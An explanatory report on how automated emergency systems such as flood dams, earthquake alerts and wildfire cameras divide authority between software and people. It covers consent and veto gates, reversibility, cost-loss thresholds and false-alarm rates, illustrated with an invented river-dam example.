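# Graded authority for autonomous emergency systems: thresholds, time limits and human confirmation

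## What graded authority means in an emergency system

Graded authority lets an automatic emergency system take some actions by itself but requires a person's agreement for others. Designers usually attach the permission to a tier, a level of alarm that fixes which actions the system may take alone. Systems of this general kind monitor rivers, earthquake faults, forests, railway lines and airspace. Designers grade authority because some mistakes do more harm than others. A mistaken text message annoys people, while a mistaken release of water from a dam may ruin their houses. A single rule for both would either delay the message too much or allow the release too readily.

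The example here and in the later calculations is an invented small river-flood system. A dam stands above a town, with gauges along the valley upstream. A surge at the highest gauge takes about ninety minutes to reach the reservoir. If the reservoir is full when the surge arrives, water pours over the spillway and into the town. Opening the gates beforehand makes room, but the released water floods fields and a campsite below the dam and cannot be recovered. If the surge is then smaller than forecast, the fields have flooded needlessly and the valley has lost part of its summer water supply. A computer makes a forecast from the gauge readings and assigns it to one of three tiers, and a duty engineer is on call day and night.

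| Tier | What the system does alone | What the engineer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory: inform and watch | Reads the gauges every minute instead of every fifteen; messages the engineer | Nothing |
| Warning: prepare and alert the public | Closes the riverside road; sends pump crews towards the town; after a two-minute pause, sends a phone alert to residents | May stop the phone alert during the pause; may recall the crews or reopen the road at any time |
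| Critical: take or request the countermeasure | Sounds the sirens at the campsite; calculates a release and requests permission for it | Whether the dam gates open |

Sending the pump crews out early is pre-positioning, which means moving crews, vehicles or supplies towards a possible emergency before anyone has confirmed it. The release is an irreversible countermeasure, one whose effects last or are very hard to undo.

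### Loops and gates

The usual terms for graded authority come from the debate over weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which argued for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, sorted robotic weapons into three categories by how much a human takes part in their actions. The same categories can describe emergency systems. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, the system acts without any human involvement.

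Official language does not always use these distinctions. In a later briefing on United States policy, Human Rights Watch (2013) pointed out that the American directive's term "autonomous weapon system" also includes weapons under human supervision. The same on-the-loop machine can therefore be called "supervised" in one document and "autonomous" in another.

For design work, the gate is a smaller and more useful unit than the loop. At a consent gate, the system acts only if a person approves in time, while at a veto gate it acts unless a person objects in time. Both gates have a time window, and the timeout default is what the system does if nobody answers within it. In the flood system, the phone alert has a veto gate and the water release has a consent gate. If the engineer is in a tunnel with no signal, the alert goes out to residents and the dam gates stay shut.

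The engineer is on the loop for the road barrier and the pump crews, supervising what the system does by itself, but in the loop for the dam gates, which need the engineer's approval. Nobody approves or supervises the faster gauge readings. The operators would probably still describe the whole installation as "on the loop", since it runs by itself with an engineer supervising. Most schemes called "human on the loop" are similar mixtures, and the term is least accurate for the countermeasure that needs human approval.

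In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, a paper on robots and other AI in critical infrastructure, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) treat the difference between supervisory override and mandatory approval as the crucial one. They expect one system to use several modes at once. AI would balance loads on a power grid without a human in the loop, because milliseconds count. Predictive maintenance would run under human supervision, and a human would have to approve high-consequence decisions about restoring a failed service. To these three familiar modes they add a fourth, "human in command", in which people set the goals, safety limits and thresholds for escalation, and the AI operates only within them. The flood system also has this mode, since a committee chose the two-minute pause and the forecasts that trigger each tier months earlier, without time pressure.

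*Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation* (Miller, 2005), a paper for the US Air Force Research Laboratory, offers an older and more exact treatment. It distinguishes seven degrees of authority, from "full" to "none", that a supervisor can give a subordinate, either of which may be a machine. Two of them correspond closely to the gates. Under "approval", the subordinate submits a plan and cannot proceed until the supervisor accepts it. Under "override", the subordinate proceeds, possibly after an agreed pause, unless the supervisor steps in. Authority can also vary between parts of the same job. In Miller's example of a drone flight to photograph a target, the subordinate needs approval to take off, has full authority to fly to the target, and can only make recommendations about the photograph.

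Miller points out that an override is useful only if the person can intervene in time and without destabilising the system, and that neither is guaranteed. Miller also notes that a subordinate who may commit $5,000 of the company's credit has more autonomy than one who must ask before spending over $100, even when the task is the same. A tier in the flood system should therefore state both that the computer may send pump crews and how many it may send.

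### The older scales behind the tiers

Both gates appear in a much older list, now known as the levels of automation. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) proposed it in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of the remote control of underwater vehicles and their manipulators. Sheridan later wrote in *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that they wanted to counter a popular notion that a system was either automated or not. Critics complained that the levels gave designers no guidance, and Sheridan replied in the same book that the 1978 report was never meant to provide any.

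*Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019) reproduces the list's ten levels in wording adapted from a restatement by Parasuraman and colleagues. At level one the computer offers no help. Over the next three levels it offers a full set of alternatives, narrows them to a few, and then suggests one. At level five it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, which is a consent gate. At level six it gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts, which is a veto gate. From level seven upward it acts first, and the human learns of the action afterwards, only on asking, only if the computer so decides, or never. The two gates are only one level apart, which is misleading for an emergency system, because if the human does not respond, the computer does nothing at level five but acts at level six.

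The scale's second weakness is that it has only one dimension, so more automation always appears to mean less human control. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, calls it "mind-limiting" for this reason and argues that designers should seek a high degree of both. A 2000 refinement, also by Parasuraman and colleagues, helps by dividing the work into four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action, carrying it out), each of which can have its own level of automation. In the flood system, the first two stages are automatic at every tier. At the critical tier, the computer also works out the release, and the engineer only accepts or refuses it. The engineer therefore bases any approval on readings, a forecast and a plan that all came from the system being checked.

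The human-factors researchers Kaber and Endsley, in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, count both monitoring an automated system and accepting or rejecting a computer's actions as forms of "out-of-the-loop" performance. The engineer at the consent gate is therefore out of the loop by their definition, although the definition from the weapons debate puts the engineer in the loop. I see no contradiction in this, because the phrase has two meanings here.

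The two uses are compatible, since the weapons definition concerns the power to stop an action and the human-factors definition concerns contact with the process. But a design review that checks only whether a person can stop an action will pass systems in which that person has too little contact with the process.

Some critics think neither human approval nor a time-limited veto is a good enough safeguard where lives are at stake. Sharkey (2018), in *Guideline for the human control of weapons systems*, reduces the levels to five and separates "must approve" from "restricted time to veto". *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, from the same campaign group, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), rejects both. It argues that approval is open to automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking, and that a short veto time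 is likely to make the bias worse. These arguments are about choosing whom to attack, so they only partly apply to a dam, where refusing to act can also drown people, but the concern about short veto times still applies.

The tiers come from a different source, cockpit alerts. *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131*, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rule on flight-crew alerts in force since January 2011, ranks alerts by how urgently the crew must notice and respond. A warning calls for immediate awareness and immediate response, a caution for immediate awareness and a later response, and an advisory for awareness and perhaps a later response. The original rule took effect in 1977, and the FAA explained on amending it that newer combinations of sight, sound and touch alert crews better than the discrete coloured lights of the first version. The current text requires warnings and cautions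 to reach the crew through at least two senses. It also requires designers to limit false and nuisance alerts and to keep the means of silencing a faulty alert out of easy reach, so that nobody operates it by "habitual reflexive action". Designers of confirmation buttons could usefully adopt that last provision. The ranking does not specify who may act, because it assumes that the crew will.

The word "warning" means different things in different systems. It is the highest rank in the cockpit but the middle one in the flood system. Sättele's *Quantifying the Reliability and Effectiveness of Early Warning Systems for Natural Hazards* (2015) reports that in Switzerland alarms go straight to people in danger, while warnings go to the responsible authorities. American alert levels rise from outlook to watch to warning. Two agencies can therefore agree that "the warning should be automatic" but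 have different events in mind.

### Lead time and the degree of automation

How much a system does alone depends heavily on its lead time, the interval between the first usable signal and the harm. The clearest account of this is the classification by Sättele, Bründl and Straub (2016), in *Quantifying the effectiveness of early warning systems for natural hazards*, which divides early warning systems by their degree of automation into alarm, warning and forecasting systems. ("Warning system" is their term for a whole installation, and has nothing to do with the middle tier above.)

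Alarm systems are fully automatic. Their sensors detect an event that has already begun, and the alarm goes off when the readings cross a threshold. Sättele and colleagues give the example of the Illgraben, a Swiss catchment prone to debris flows, which are fast surges of mud and rock. Three geophones measure ground shaking and two radar devices measure flow depth. When the readings cross the thresholds, sirens and red lights come on at three stations along the channel, and the operators receive the information at the same time as the public. The lead time is five to fifteen minutes.

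Warning systems monitor precursors and have two decision stages. When a threshold is passed, the system alerts experts, who decide what to do. At Preonzo, also in Switzerland, five extensometers and a surveying instrument with fourteen reflectors tracked a slowly loosening slope. Once the movement passed the thresholds, specialists studied the displacement data, used a model to estimate when the slope would fail, and decided on further measures. The authorities evacuated the factories and the road below. The specialists and authorities had days to act before about 300,000 cubic metres of rock came down on 15 May 2012.

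Forecasting systems have the least automation, and no threshold starts the analysis. At the Swiss avalanche service, experts regularly study observers' reports and data from about 160 snow and weather stations. They then publish a bulletin that gives each region one of five danger levels for the next day. Local safety officers use the bulletin and their own judgement of the slopes to decide whether to close roads or set off controlled avalanches.

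Sättele's dissertation describes a trade-off between lead time and information that underlies the three classes. Measurements of an event in progress provide a lot of information about it but leave little time to respond. Precursors leave more time, but for sudden processes such as avalanches and flash floods they provide much less information. A designer can therefore often give a person more time only by giving that person worse evidence. Slow processes are an exception because they have both clear precursors and a long lead time.

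Earthquakes are at one extreme because they leave too little time for an engineer to confirm an alarm. The Japanese railway alarm UrEDAS, which dates from 1982, detects the faster, weaker primary waves along the Shinkansen high-speed line and cuts power to trains near the endangered area before the destructive waves arrive. To save time, its software does not store the readings first. The tsunami system built for Indonesia after the 2004 disaster has twenty to forty minutes between the earthquake and the wave. Its sensors and simulations run automatically, but staff still issue the warning.

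These cases differ too much to show that the boundary between automatic and human decisions lies somewhere between the Illgraben's fifteen minutes at most and Indonesia's twenty at least. A tsunami warning can empty a coastline, whereas a red light beside a stream stops a few walkers, so the consequences of a mistake may explain Indonesia's use of a human just as well as the extra minutes do. The kind of hazard doesn't determine the boundary either. Volcanoes usually give hours or days of notice, and experts at the Alaska Volcano Observatory assign the danger level. On Mount Ruapehu in New Zealand, however, a ski area lies in the path of lahars, or volcanic mudflows, and automatic loudspeakers give skiers instructions within seconds. River floods rise over days or weeks and flash floods within minutes or hours, so two flood systems may reasonably divide the work between computer and engineer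 in opposite ways.

Although too little lead time rules out human involvement in a decision, ample lead time does not require it. Forecasters at the German weather service have more time than any railway does, and the service built AutoWARN to generate proposed warnings automatically, which the forecasters review before deciding.

The classification is limited as a guide to graded authority because people can reverse all the automatic actions it lists for alarm systems (sirens, lights, road barriers and power cuts) within the hour if the alarm was false. Some much larger countermeasures are also controlled automatically, such as the Maeslant storm-surge barrier near Rotterdam, but a short lead time alone is a poor argument for automating them. A shorter lead time increases the pressure to automate equally whether the action is turning on a red light or opening a dam.

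The flood system, with its ninety minutes, falls between the Illgraben and Preonzo. Detection, transmission and moving the gates use up enough of that time to leave no comfortable margin, even for an engineer with only one decision to make. Any such design therefore has to settle where in the chain a person should stand (setting the limits beforehand, holding a veto, or consenting to each release) and whether a person in that place can do anything useful in the time left.

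## Deciding which actions the system may take alone

The right role for a person differs from one action to the next, even within a single alarm. The designer therefore starts by listing every action the system could take, including minor ones such as sending text messages. For each action, the designer records what harm it would do if the hazard turned out not to exist, whether and how fast the operators could undo it, what harm a delay would do, who would bear the harm, and what independent evidence could confirm the hazard. The designer then decides who may order each action.

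Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes a similar rule for AI agents that write, defend and attack software. It has five criteria. Consequence is the harm if the action is wrong, and reversibility is whether and how quickly someone can undo it. Time-criticality compares the time the decision allows with the time a competent person needs to review it. Verifiability is whether a check independent of the acting system exists, and adversarial exposure is whether an attacker could shape the inputs. Ghanem ranks reversibility highest because it limits the damage an error does. Few people have a motive to fake a river surge, so the list here drops adversarial exposure and adds the question of who bears the harm. A missile-warning system would need both criteria. Ghanem's subject is software security, and the extension to rivers is this report's own.

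The table below works through the procedure for the flood system. All its entries are illustrative.

| Action | Cost if the alarm is false | Time to undo | Cost of delay | Who bears the harm of a mistake | Independent evidence | First assignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notify staff | Lost sleep; less attention next time | Seconds | High: every later step waits for it | The engineer on call | None needed | Alone |
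| Move rescue boats | Fuel and overtime; no boats elsewhere | Forty minutes, the drive back | Moderate: the road may flood first | People in the next valley | Rain radar | Alone, but only one of the two boats |
| Close the riverside road | Detours, including for ambulances | Minutes | High once water reaches the road | Drivers and patients | Roadside camera | Alone |
| Alert the public to evacuate | Accidents and falls; less trust next time | Minutes for the message, hours for the journeys | Very high: people may drown | Residents, above all frail ones | Second gauge, twenty-five minutes downstream | Alone after a pause, riverside streets first |
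| Release water from the dam | Flooded fields and campsite; lost summer water | Never | Very high: the spillway overflows into the town | Farmers and campers | Second gauge and reservoir level | A person |

The system may send the staff message alone, because a needless message does almost no harm and a late one delays everything else. It may not release water alone, because a release can't be undone and harms different people from those it protects. The system may close the road without added limits, but it may send the boats and the evacuation alert only within set limits. This is close to what Ghanem calls an action envelope, a class of actions, with bounds, that an accountable person approves in advance. The system takes actions inside the envelope immediately, and people audit a sample afterwards. Actions outside it must wait for approval, and if an action can't wait, the system may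 not take it.

Ghanem is less clear about irreversible actions that cannot wait. The text defines the envelope by reversibility, which would exclude a dam release. But Ghanem's rule for assigning autonomy levels also allows an urgent action that has a good independent check, even if it is irreversible. If a surge first appeared at the lowest gauge, with fifteen minutes left, the system would have to keep the dam gates shut under the definition but might be allowed to open them under the assignment rule. A designer has to settle this in writing beforehand, and the flood system keeps the gates shut.

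Requiring human approval for every action is also an unsafe default. Ghanem argues that people who must approve many actions become complacent and catch fewer errors than a sampled audit would.

Designers can easily fill in the column for independent evidence too generously. Ghanem measures independence by dividing the rate at which a checker misses the acting system's own errors by the rate at which it misses errors from elsewhere. A ratio of one means the two fail independently. The same idea works for gauges. Suppose the second gauge reads falsely high on 2 per cent of nights overall, but on 20 per cent of the nights when the first gauge does, because the same storm jams both with branches. The ratio is ten, so the second gauge confirms far less than its separate location suggests. A camera on a bridge, or a phone call to a farm upstream, may provide better confirmation than a third gauge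 of the same make.

### The limits of reversibility

Designers usually let the system take reversible actions alone and leave irreversible ones to a person. The flood table follows this pattern, but several of the actions it classes as reversible have effects that remain after the action is undone.

Moving the boats is a standard precaution because the crew can always turn round, but it leaves another place without boats while they are away. Suppose the system sends both boats needlessly twelve times a year, for three hours each time. They are then away for 36 hours, or 0.4 per cent of the year. If emergencies in a neighbouring valley came at random times, the boats would be away for only 0.4 per cent of them. But the rain that sets off false alarms in one valley also falls in the next. If one in five of the neighbour's emergencies comes during those 36 hours, the chance that the boats are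 away when needed is about fifty times higher. The table therefore lets the computer send only one boat. *A Generative AI-Driven Reliability Layer for Action-Oriented Disaster Resilience* (Lim, 2026) reports that city officials already see this problem with volunteers, when several teams arrive at one site while other sites go unattended.

An evacuation alert is reversible only until people act on it. Operators can retract the message within minutes, but by then some residents are driving on a wet road in the dark, and a care home may have begun to move its patients. The retraction also won't reach anyone who has stopped looking at their phone. The harm of a false evacuation grows with the number of people who obey and the distance they have to go. A false alert that sends residents of the riverside streets to a school up the hill would do much less harm than one that sends everyone to the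 next town, even if both take equally long to withdraw.

Two actions that each pass the test can fail it when combined. Closing a road passes because raising the barrier takes only minutes, but if the road is also the way out of the lower streets, the closure traps the people whom the alert has told to leave. The designer should therefore also check pairs of actions that share a road, a crew or a telephone network, and fix the order in which the system may take them.

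Waiting can be irreversible too. An engineer who declines to open the gates can still open them later, but only until the surge arrives. After that the reservoir is full and a release no longer makes room, so the refusal becomes permanent even if nobody decided that it should. When neither action can be undone, reversibility is no basis for choosing between them. The choice then requires a threshold based on how likely the flood is and how bad each mistake would be.

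### Climate RADAR's three tests

Lim's report describes Climate RADAR, a system that uses large language models to turn forecasts of floods and heatwaves into instructions for residents, volunteers and city staff. For each district it calculates a risk index, R = αH + βE + γV + δS, where H is the hazard, E is exposure, V is the population's vulnerability and S is social and behavioural signals. The system estimates the weights statistically from past disasters and reports the index with an uncertainty.

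Under Lim's rule, the system may move supplies into place, send targeted notifications or give people routes on its own if three conditions hold. The uncertainty must be below a set limit. The "harm potential", which Lim defines as the number of people exposed multiplied by the severity of the hazard, must also be below a set limit. And the action must fit within a safety budget, a set of caps on what the system may do before anyone checks it. If any condition fails, the decision goes to an operator with a package of the evidence.

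The most practical part is the safety budget, which limits the first notification to 20 per cent of the people at risk in the first two minutes. The system widens the audience as corroboration arrives. It retracts or corrects a message within three minutes if the estimated risk falls below a "do-no-harm" threshold. Elderly people and people with limited mobility get at most two alerts an hour. Sounding citywide sirens and opening shelters require an operator's confirmation, and the system logs the reasons.

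These caps limit the harm from a mistake only if contrary evidence arrives quickly. With 5,000 people at risk in the invented town, the first notification would reach up to 1,000. If the top gauge has jammed, it will give the same false reading three minutes later, and the second gauge cannot reveal the error for another twenty-two minutes. The retraction would come long after people had left their homes. In a real flood, the other 4,000 would wait twenty-five of the ninety minutes for corroboration. The flood system would need caps matched to the speed of its gauges, and it should choose the first 20 per cent by their distance from the river.

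The autonomous tier is still a plan, which Lim lists under future work. The study with 52 participants measured how people responded to the system's recommendations. The share who took the recommended protective action rose from 41.9 to 79.4 per cent, and the typical delay fell from 20.3 to 11.7 minutes. These large gains suggest that clear instructions help, but they do not show whether the three tests pick the right moments to act without an operator. Lim also describes replay tests of the retractions and of the handover to an operator, but gives no success rates.

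A more basic problem with the harm test is that it uses the severity of the hazard where it should use the harm of a wrong action. Take two surges, with severity on an invented scale from one to ten. The small one threatens 200 people at severity two, so its harm potential is 400. The large one threatens 5,000 people at severity nine, so its harm potential is 45,000, about 112 times as high. With a harm limit of 5,000, the system would warn people of the small surge at once but wait for an operator before warning them of the large one. A factor of 25 in the increase comes from the number of people, which is reasonable because a false alarm to 5,000 people does more damage than one to 200. The remaining factor of 4.5 comes from the severity of the flood, which makes waiting more dangerous but doesn't make an unnecessary evacuation any more dangerous.

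The rule therefore sends the most serious emergencies through the slowest approval step. It also conflicts with another part of Lim's design, which sets the thresholds for evacuation messages on the basis that a missed emergency is worse than a false alarm. The safety budget cannot fix this, because a case that fails the harm test goes to the operator even if the proposed message is small and can be retracted.

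Lim's rule has some merit. City staff told Lim they worried about who would be responsible for a wrong recommendation, and that worry is greatest in the largest emergencies. A well-staffed control room may also answer in seconds, but a small river has only one engineer, who may be asleep. Ghanem avoids this problem by defining consequence as the harm done if the action is wrong. The flood table also avoids it by listing the harm from a false alarm and the harm from delay in separate columns. When a mistaken action would do little harm, a more severe hazard is a reason to let the system act sooner.

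### How far to trust an AI agent

Climate RADAR's plan would let software built on language models act alone in some emergencies. *Trust Before Autonomy* (Angelidis, Evangelatos and colleagues, October 2026) argues that such software should be shown to be trustworthy first. The paper is about AI agents that fetch satellite images, run mapping tools on them and answer questions about a disaster. It sets out five levels of autonomy, each named after the role left to the person.

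| The person's role | What the agent does | What present evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Retrieves images and answers simple look-ups | Partly supported |
| Collaborator | Drafts a product, such as a flood map, for an analyst to edit | Partly supported |
| Consultant | Carries out a task of several steps, with checkpoints | Short tasks only |
| Approver | Produces a finished map for a person to approve | Not supported |
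| Observer | Acts without approval | Minor sub-tasks only, such as screening out cloudy images |

The evidence comes from twelve published benchmarks. On one of them, OpenAI's GPT-4o chose the right tool in 67.7 per cent of steps but gave the right final answer to 9.8 per cent of questions about optical images. On DORA, a disaster benchmark, the best of five agents trailed an expert's sequence of steps by 7 percentage points on tasks with two or three tool calls, and by 56 points on tasks with eleven or more. An agent may therefore finish every step without an error message and still be wrong, and this risk generally rises with the length of the task.

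Results on declining to answer matter even more for emergency work. One benchmark mixed solvable tasks with unsolvable ones, which models were supposed to refuse. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored highest on the solvable tasks but lowest on the unsolvable ones, rejecting only 17 per cent of them. OpenAI's o4-mini rejected 90 per cent of the unsolvable tasks, but by the paper's estimate it also rejected about 23 per cent of the tasks it could have solved. The same problem arises in a flood system when a gauge stops transmitting. The system should then output "unknown", because a plausible number could be disastrous.

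The most recent models tested in these benchmarks include GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Newer models have since replaced them, so the accuracy figures probably understate what an agent could do now. The gaps in the testing are harder to dismiss. Only one of the twelve benchmarks repeated its runs, only three included unanswerable tasks, and none checked whether an agent's stated confidence matched how often it was right. Lim's first test, a limit on uncertainty, relies on that match. Climate RADAR checks the calibration of its risk index, but an agent that wrote its own maps and routes would need the same check on those. Angelidis and colleagues propose that agents pass staged tests, including replays of archived emergencies, as they gain authority.

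The two papers also disagree about which mistake is worse. Lim gives more weight to misses, whereas Angelidis and colleagues consider a confident wrong map more harmful than a late one or none. Each view suits its own product. People who get no alert may stay in the water's path. Rescuers who get no new map can still use the old one, but a wrong map sends them to the wrong place. The disagreement is sharpest over route guidance, which Lim would allow the system to issue alone. A route is a map that residents follow at once, and a wrong one may lead them into the flood. Route guidance would therefore need its own row in the flood table and, for now, a person's approval.

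None of this counts against simple threshold alarms such as the sirens on the Illgraben, which engineers can test season after season. Angelidis and colleagues are concerned with which component has the authority to act. A flood system could reasonably close the road automatically when a gauge reading crosses a threshold, but still hold an AI agent's damage map until an analyst has reviewed it.

### Wildfire cameras as an advisory tier

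Fire agencies in the western United States already use AI in an assistive role. ALERTCalifornia, a programme at the University of California San Diego, runs a network of nearly 1,300 mountaintop cameras, and software searches the images for smoke. According to the programme, the software sends firefighters an estimated location and a percentage of certainty. Trained staff called watchstanders then check the detection, and crews respond if the staff confirm it. On 11 September 2023 the software reported a possible fire near Grass Valley at 5:19 a.m. Firefighters were already there when the first emergency call came 42 minutes later, and the fire burned less than a quarter of an acre.

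People mainly check whether the detected smoke is real. Pano AI, a company that sells a similar service to utilities and fire agencies, has analysts compare each detection with the camera footage to rule out fog, dust and cloud, as its chief executive Sonia Kastner explained in Scientific American's *Can AI stop wildfires before they start?*. Kastner told WHQR (2026) that the software had once mistaken a snow blower on a Colorado mountain for a fire. *The first five minutes* (Mori, 2026) reports that in California the software itself compares camera angles to verify the location, and crews see live pictures before they leave the station, so they can tell a wildfire from a prescribed burn. Confirming a fire does not settle the main decisions. Patrick Roberts of the research group RAND told Pineda and Peterson (2026), in *Oregon and other states across the wildfire-prone Western US are using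 AI*, that people must still decide whether to send help, keep watching or evacuate.

The cameras find fires early. *AI Cameras Catch Fires Early* (Heydenfeldt, 2025) cites figures from the state fire agency, CAL FIRE, showing that the Californian system identified 1,668 fires in 2024, 636 of them before the dispatch computer had any record. In SecurityInfoWatch's *AI camera network expands wildfire detection across California*, the agency's Phillip SeLegue gave a total of 3,600 fires for 2025, with more than half of the alerts coming before any emergency call. These totals leave out the alerts that watchstanders rejected, so they don't measure how much the human check adds.

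The check also keeps crews available during the weeks when several fires burn at once. Neal Driscoll, who directs the Californian programme, told Scientific American that fire services used to send a battalion just to find out whether a reported fire was real. Looking at a camera takes far fewer resources.

CAL FIRE's accounts of the order of events do not quite agree. SeLegue told Heydenfeldt that trained personnel review and validate all alerts. A month later, asked how far the agency trusts the system, he said in Tracy (2025), in *Eyes in the Sky*, that on receiving a detection "we're already starting the process of sending resources to it". Both statements can be true if dispatchers prepare a crew while a colleague studies the picture. In that case the detection starts the dispatch, and the review serves to stop it. The agency is then using an advisory-tier system as a warning-tier one,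 probably for good reasons, since a fire engine can turn round. But an engine on its way to a dust cloud is unavailable to its own district, just as the rescue boats were. An agency that works this way should give early dispatch its own row in the table, with a limit on how many engines may leave before someone has looked at the picture.

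## Setting the thresholds between tiers

The table of actions specifies who may order each action, but designers must still decide how likely a flood has to be before the system moves up a tier. If they require near certainty, the warning will come too late, but if any odd gauge reading is enough, the system will flood fields unnecessarily. The usual starting point is the cost-loss rule, which meteorologists have long applied to decisions such as whether to protect an orchard from frost.

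### The cost-loss rule

Suppose an action costs C whether or not the flood comes. Without the action a flood would do damage D, and the action would prevent a part of that damage, L. If the probability of a flood is p, doing nothing costs pD on average, while acting costs C + p(D − L). Acting is cheaper when C + p(D − L) < pD, which simplifies to

p > C/L.

The threshold depends on how much damage can be prevented, not on the total damage D. For example, if a flood will wreck the riverside whatever anyone does, that damage is not a reason to open the dam gates.

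The more an action costs, therefore, the higher its threshold. The figures below are invented, and the losses include a money value for deaths and injuries.

| Tier | Cost of acting, C | Loss prevented, L | Threshold, C/L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory: wake the engineer, read the gauges more often | $100 | $100,000 | 0.1% |
| Warning: close the road, send crews, alert residents | $100,000 | $2 million | 5% |
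| Critical: release water | $1.2 million | $3 million | 40% |

If every cost is actually twice the designer's estimate, the advisory threshold should rise from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent, which hardly matters, but the release threshold should rise from 40 to 80 per cent, which changes the decision on many nights. Most of the effort of estimating costs therefore belongs in the last row.

The losses also depend on what the lower tiers have already achieved. The $3 million figure applies if the phone alert has emptied the riverside streets, so that the release protects mainly buildings. If the phone network is down and people are still in bed, the release might prevent $6 million of harm, and its threshold would fall to 20 per cent. A fixed threshold for the critical tier would therefore be wrong in one of the two cases.

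The rule also leaves out the option of waiting for better evidence, which the engineer often has. Suppose the second gauge will show twenty-five minutes later whether the surge is real, but a release delayed until then prevents only $2 million of damage instead of $3 million. At a probability of 45 per cent, releasing at once gains 0.45 × $3 million − $1.2 million, or $150,000 on average. Waiting, and releasing only if the surge is real, gains 0.45 × ($2 million − $1.2 million), or $360,000. Waiting is therefore better at 45 per cent, even though that is above C/L, and releasing at once is better than waiting only above about 55 per cent. If the delay halves what a phone alert prevents, the same calculation raises the threshold for an immediate alert from 5 to about 9 per cent. The threshold rises more for the release because waiting avoids a much larger expense when the alarm is false.

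### Rare hazards and false alarms

The rule needs the probability that a surge is real, and after a gauge alarm that probability is much lower than most people expect. Suppose a surge is present in 1 time window in 100,000, and a detector catches 95 per cent of surges but raises a false alarm in 1 of every 1,000 windows without one. Over ten million windows, it would catch 95 of 100 surges and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about 1 per cent of its alarms would be real. Windows without a surge are so much more common that even a low error rate produces far more false alarms than real ones.

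With fifteen-minute windows, these rates mean about one real surge every three years and 35 false alarms a year. A 1 per cent probability of a real surge justifies waking the engineer but is well below the warning and critical thresholds.

Adding a second gauge of the same quality changes the results by an amount that depends on how the designer combines the two. In the last row below, when the first gauge gives a false alarm, the second gives one in the same window one time in ten, instead of one time in a thousand.

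| Alarm rule | Surges caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gauge | 95% | 35 a year | 0.9% |
| Either of two gauges | 99.8% | 70 a year | 0.5% |
| Both gauges, independent | 90% | One in 29 years | 90% |
| Both gauges, with a shared fault | 90% | 3 or 4 a year | 8% |

Requiring both gauges to signal a surge raises the probability that it is real enough to justify a release, but misses twice as many surges as relying on one gauge. Accepting a signal from either gauge misses almost none, and the resulting probability of 0.5 per cent still exceeds the advisory threshold. A designer can sensibly accept either gauge at the bottom tier and require both at the top.

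The shared fault removes nearly all the benefit of using two gauges. It could be storm debris, as before, or a failure in a radio mast that both gauges use. Earthquake networks face this problem too. Five stations contributed to a false US earthquake alert in December 2025, and three of them had the same communications failure, according to USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026).

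Context, like instruments, can supply evidence. Suppose all the surges come in storms, which take up 1 per cent of the year. During a storm, a surge is present in 1 window in 1,000, a hundred times the year-round rate. Even if debris makes false alarms five times as common in storms, an alarm from one gauge means a 16 per cent chance of a surge. That is enough to alert residents, while the same reading on a dry night is enough only to wake the engineer. The designer should therefore fix the thresholds as probabilities and let the gauge reading that triggers each tier vary with the weather.

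### ShakeAlert's two thresholds

Few operators publish thresholds as probabilities. ShakeAlert, the earthquake early warning system that the US Geological Survey (USGS) runs for California, Oregon and Washington, uses magnitude and shaking intensity. Magnitude measures the earthquake's size at its source. Modified Mercalli Intensity (MMI) describes the shaking at a particular place. Shaking of MMI 3 may feel like a passing truck, while MMI 6 is strong and potentially damaging. USGS and the three states set minimum values for both measures. Licensed operators then choose their own thresholds, at or above those minimums, for alerting phones or, as USGS's *ShakeAlert®* describes, slowing trains.

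Wireless Emergency Alerts, the government messages that reach most phones without an app, require an estimated magnitude of at least 5.0 and expected shaking of at least 4 on the Modified Mercalli Intensity (MMI) scale. The MyShake app requires only magnitude 4.5 and MMI 3, according to the State of California's *Earthquake Warning California*. Both intensity thresholds are well below the strong shaking that ShakeAlert is mainly meant to warn about.

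*How low should we alert?* (Saunders, Minson and Baltay, 2022) explains that actual earthquake shaking varies around the prediction, so operators who alert only the places where they predict strong shaking miss others that will experience it. Using 143 past earthquakes, Saunders and colleagues looked for thresholds that balanced missed alerts against "precautionary" ones, which reach people who feel less than the target level of shaking. The thresholds that struck this balance also gave the longest warning times.

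A rough calculation turns these intensities back into probabilities. ShakeAlert's predictions have a typical error of about 0.75 MMI units, and the predicted intensity at the edge of its MMI 4 area is 3.5. If the errors follow a bell curve, a person at that edge has about a 1 in 250 chance of shaking that rounds to MMI 6 or more. At the edge of the MMI 5 area, the chance is about 1 in 11. Crouching under a table is so little trouble that 1 in 250 is a reasonable threshold for it. A higher probability would be a better threshold for a factory that loses a day's output whenever it stops the line.

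McGuire, Ulberg and colleagues (2025), in *ShakeAlert® Version 3, Expected Performance in Large Earthquakes*, tested the effect of raising either threshold. They replayed recordings from the American West Coast and Japan, including almost 1,900 records of strong shaking, through the software that went live in March 2024. Raising one threshold had a very different effect from raising the other.

Operators could raise the magnitude threshold to about 5.5 with almost no drawback in a large earthquake, because even the first estimate would probably exceed that. The great majority of alerts with estimates below 5.5 are for earthquakes that do no damage.

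Raising the intensity threshold from MMI 4 to MMI 5 reduced warning time. People need between 5 and 15 seconds to drop, take cover and hold on. If transmitting data and delivering alerts takes five seconds, only about a quarter of the sites with strong shaking would get more than ten seconds of warning at the MMI 5 threshold in onshore earthquakes of magnitude 6 to 7. In the magnitude 6.4 Ferndale earthquake of 2022, sites that reached MMI 7 had up to 17 seconds of warning at the MMI 4 threshold and up to 11 at MMI 5, not counting delivery delays.

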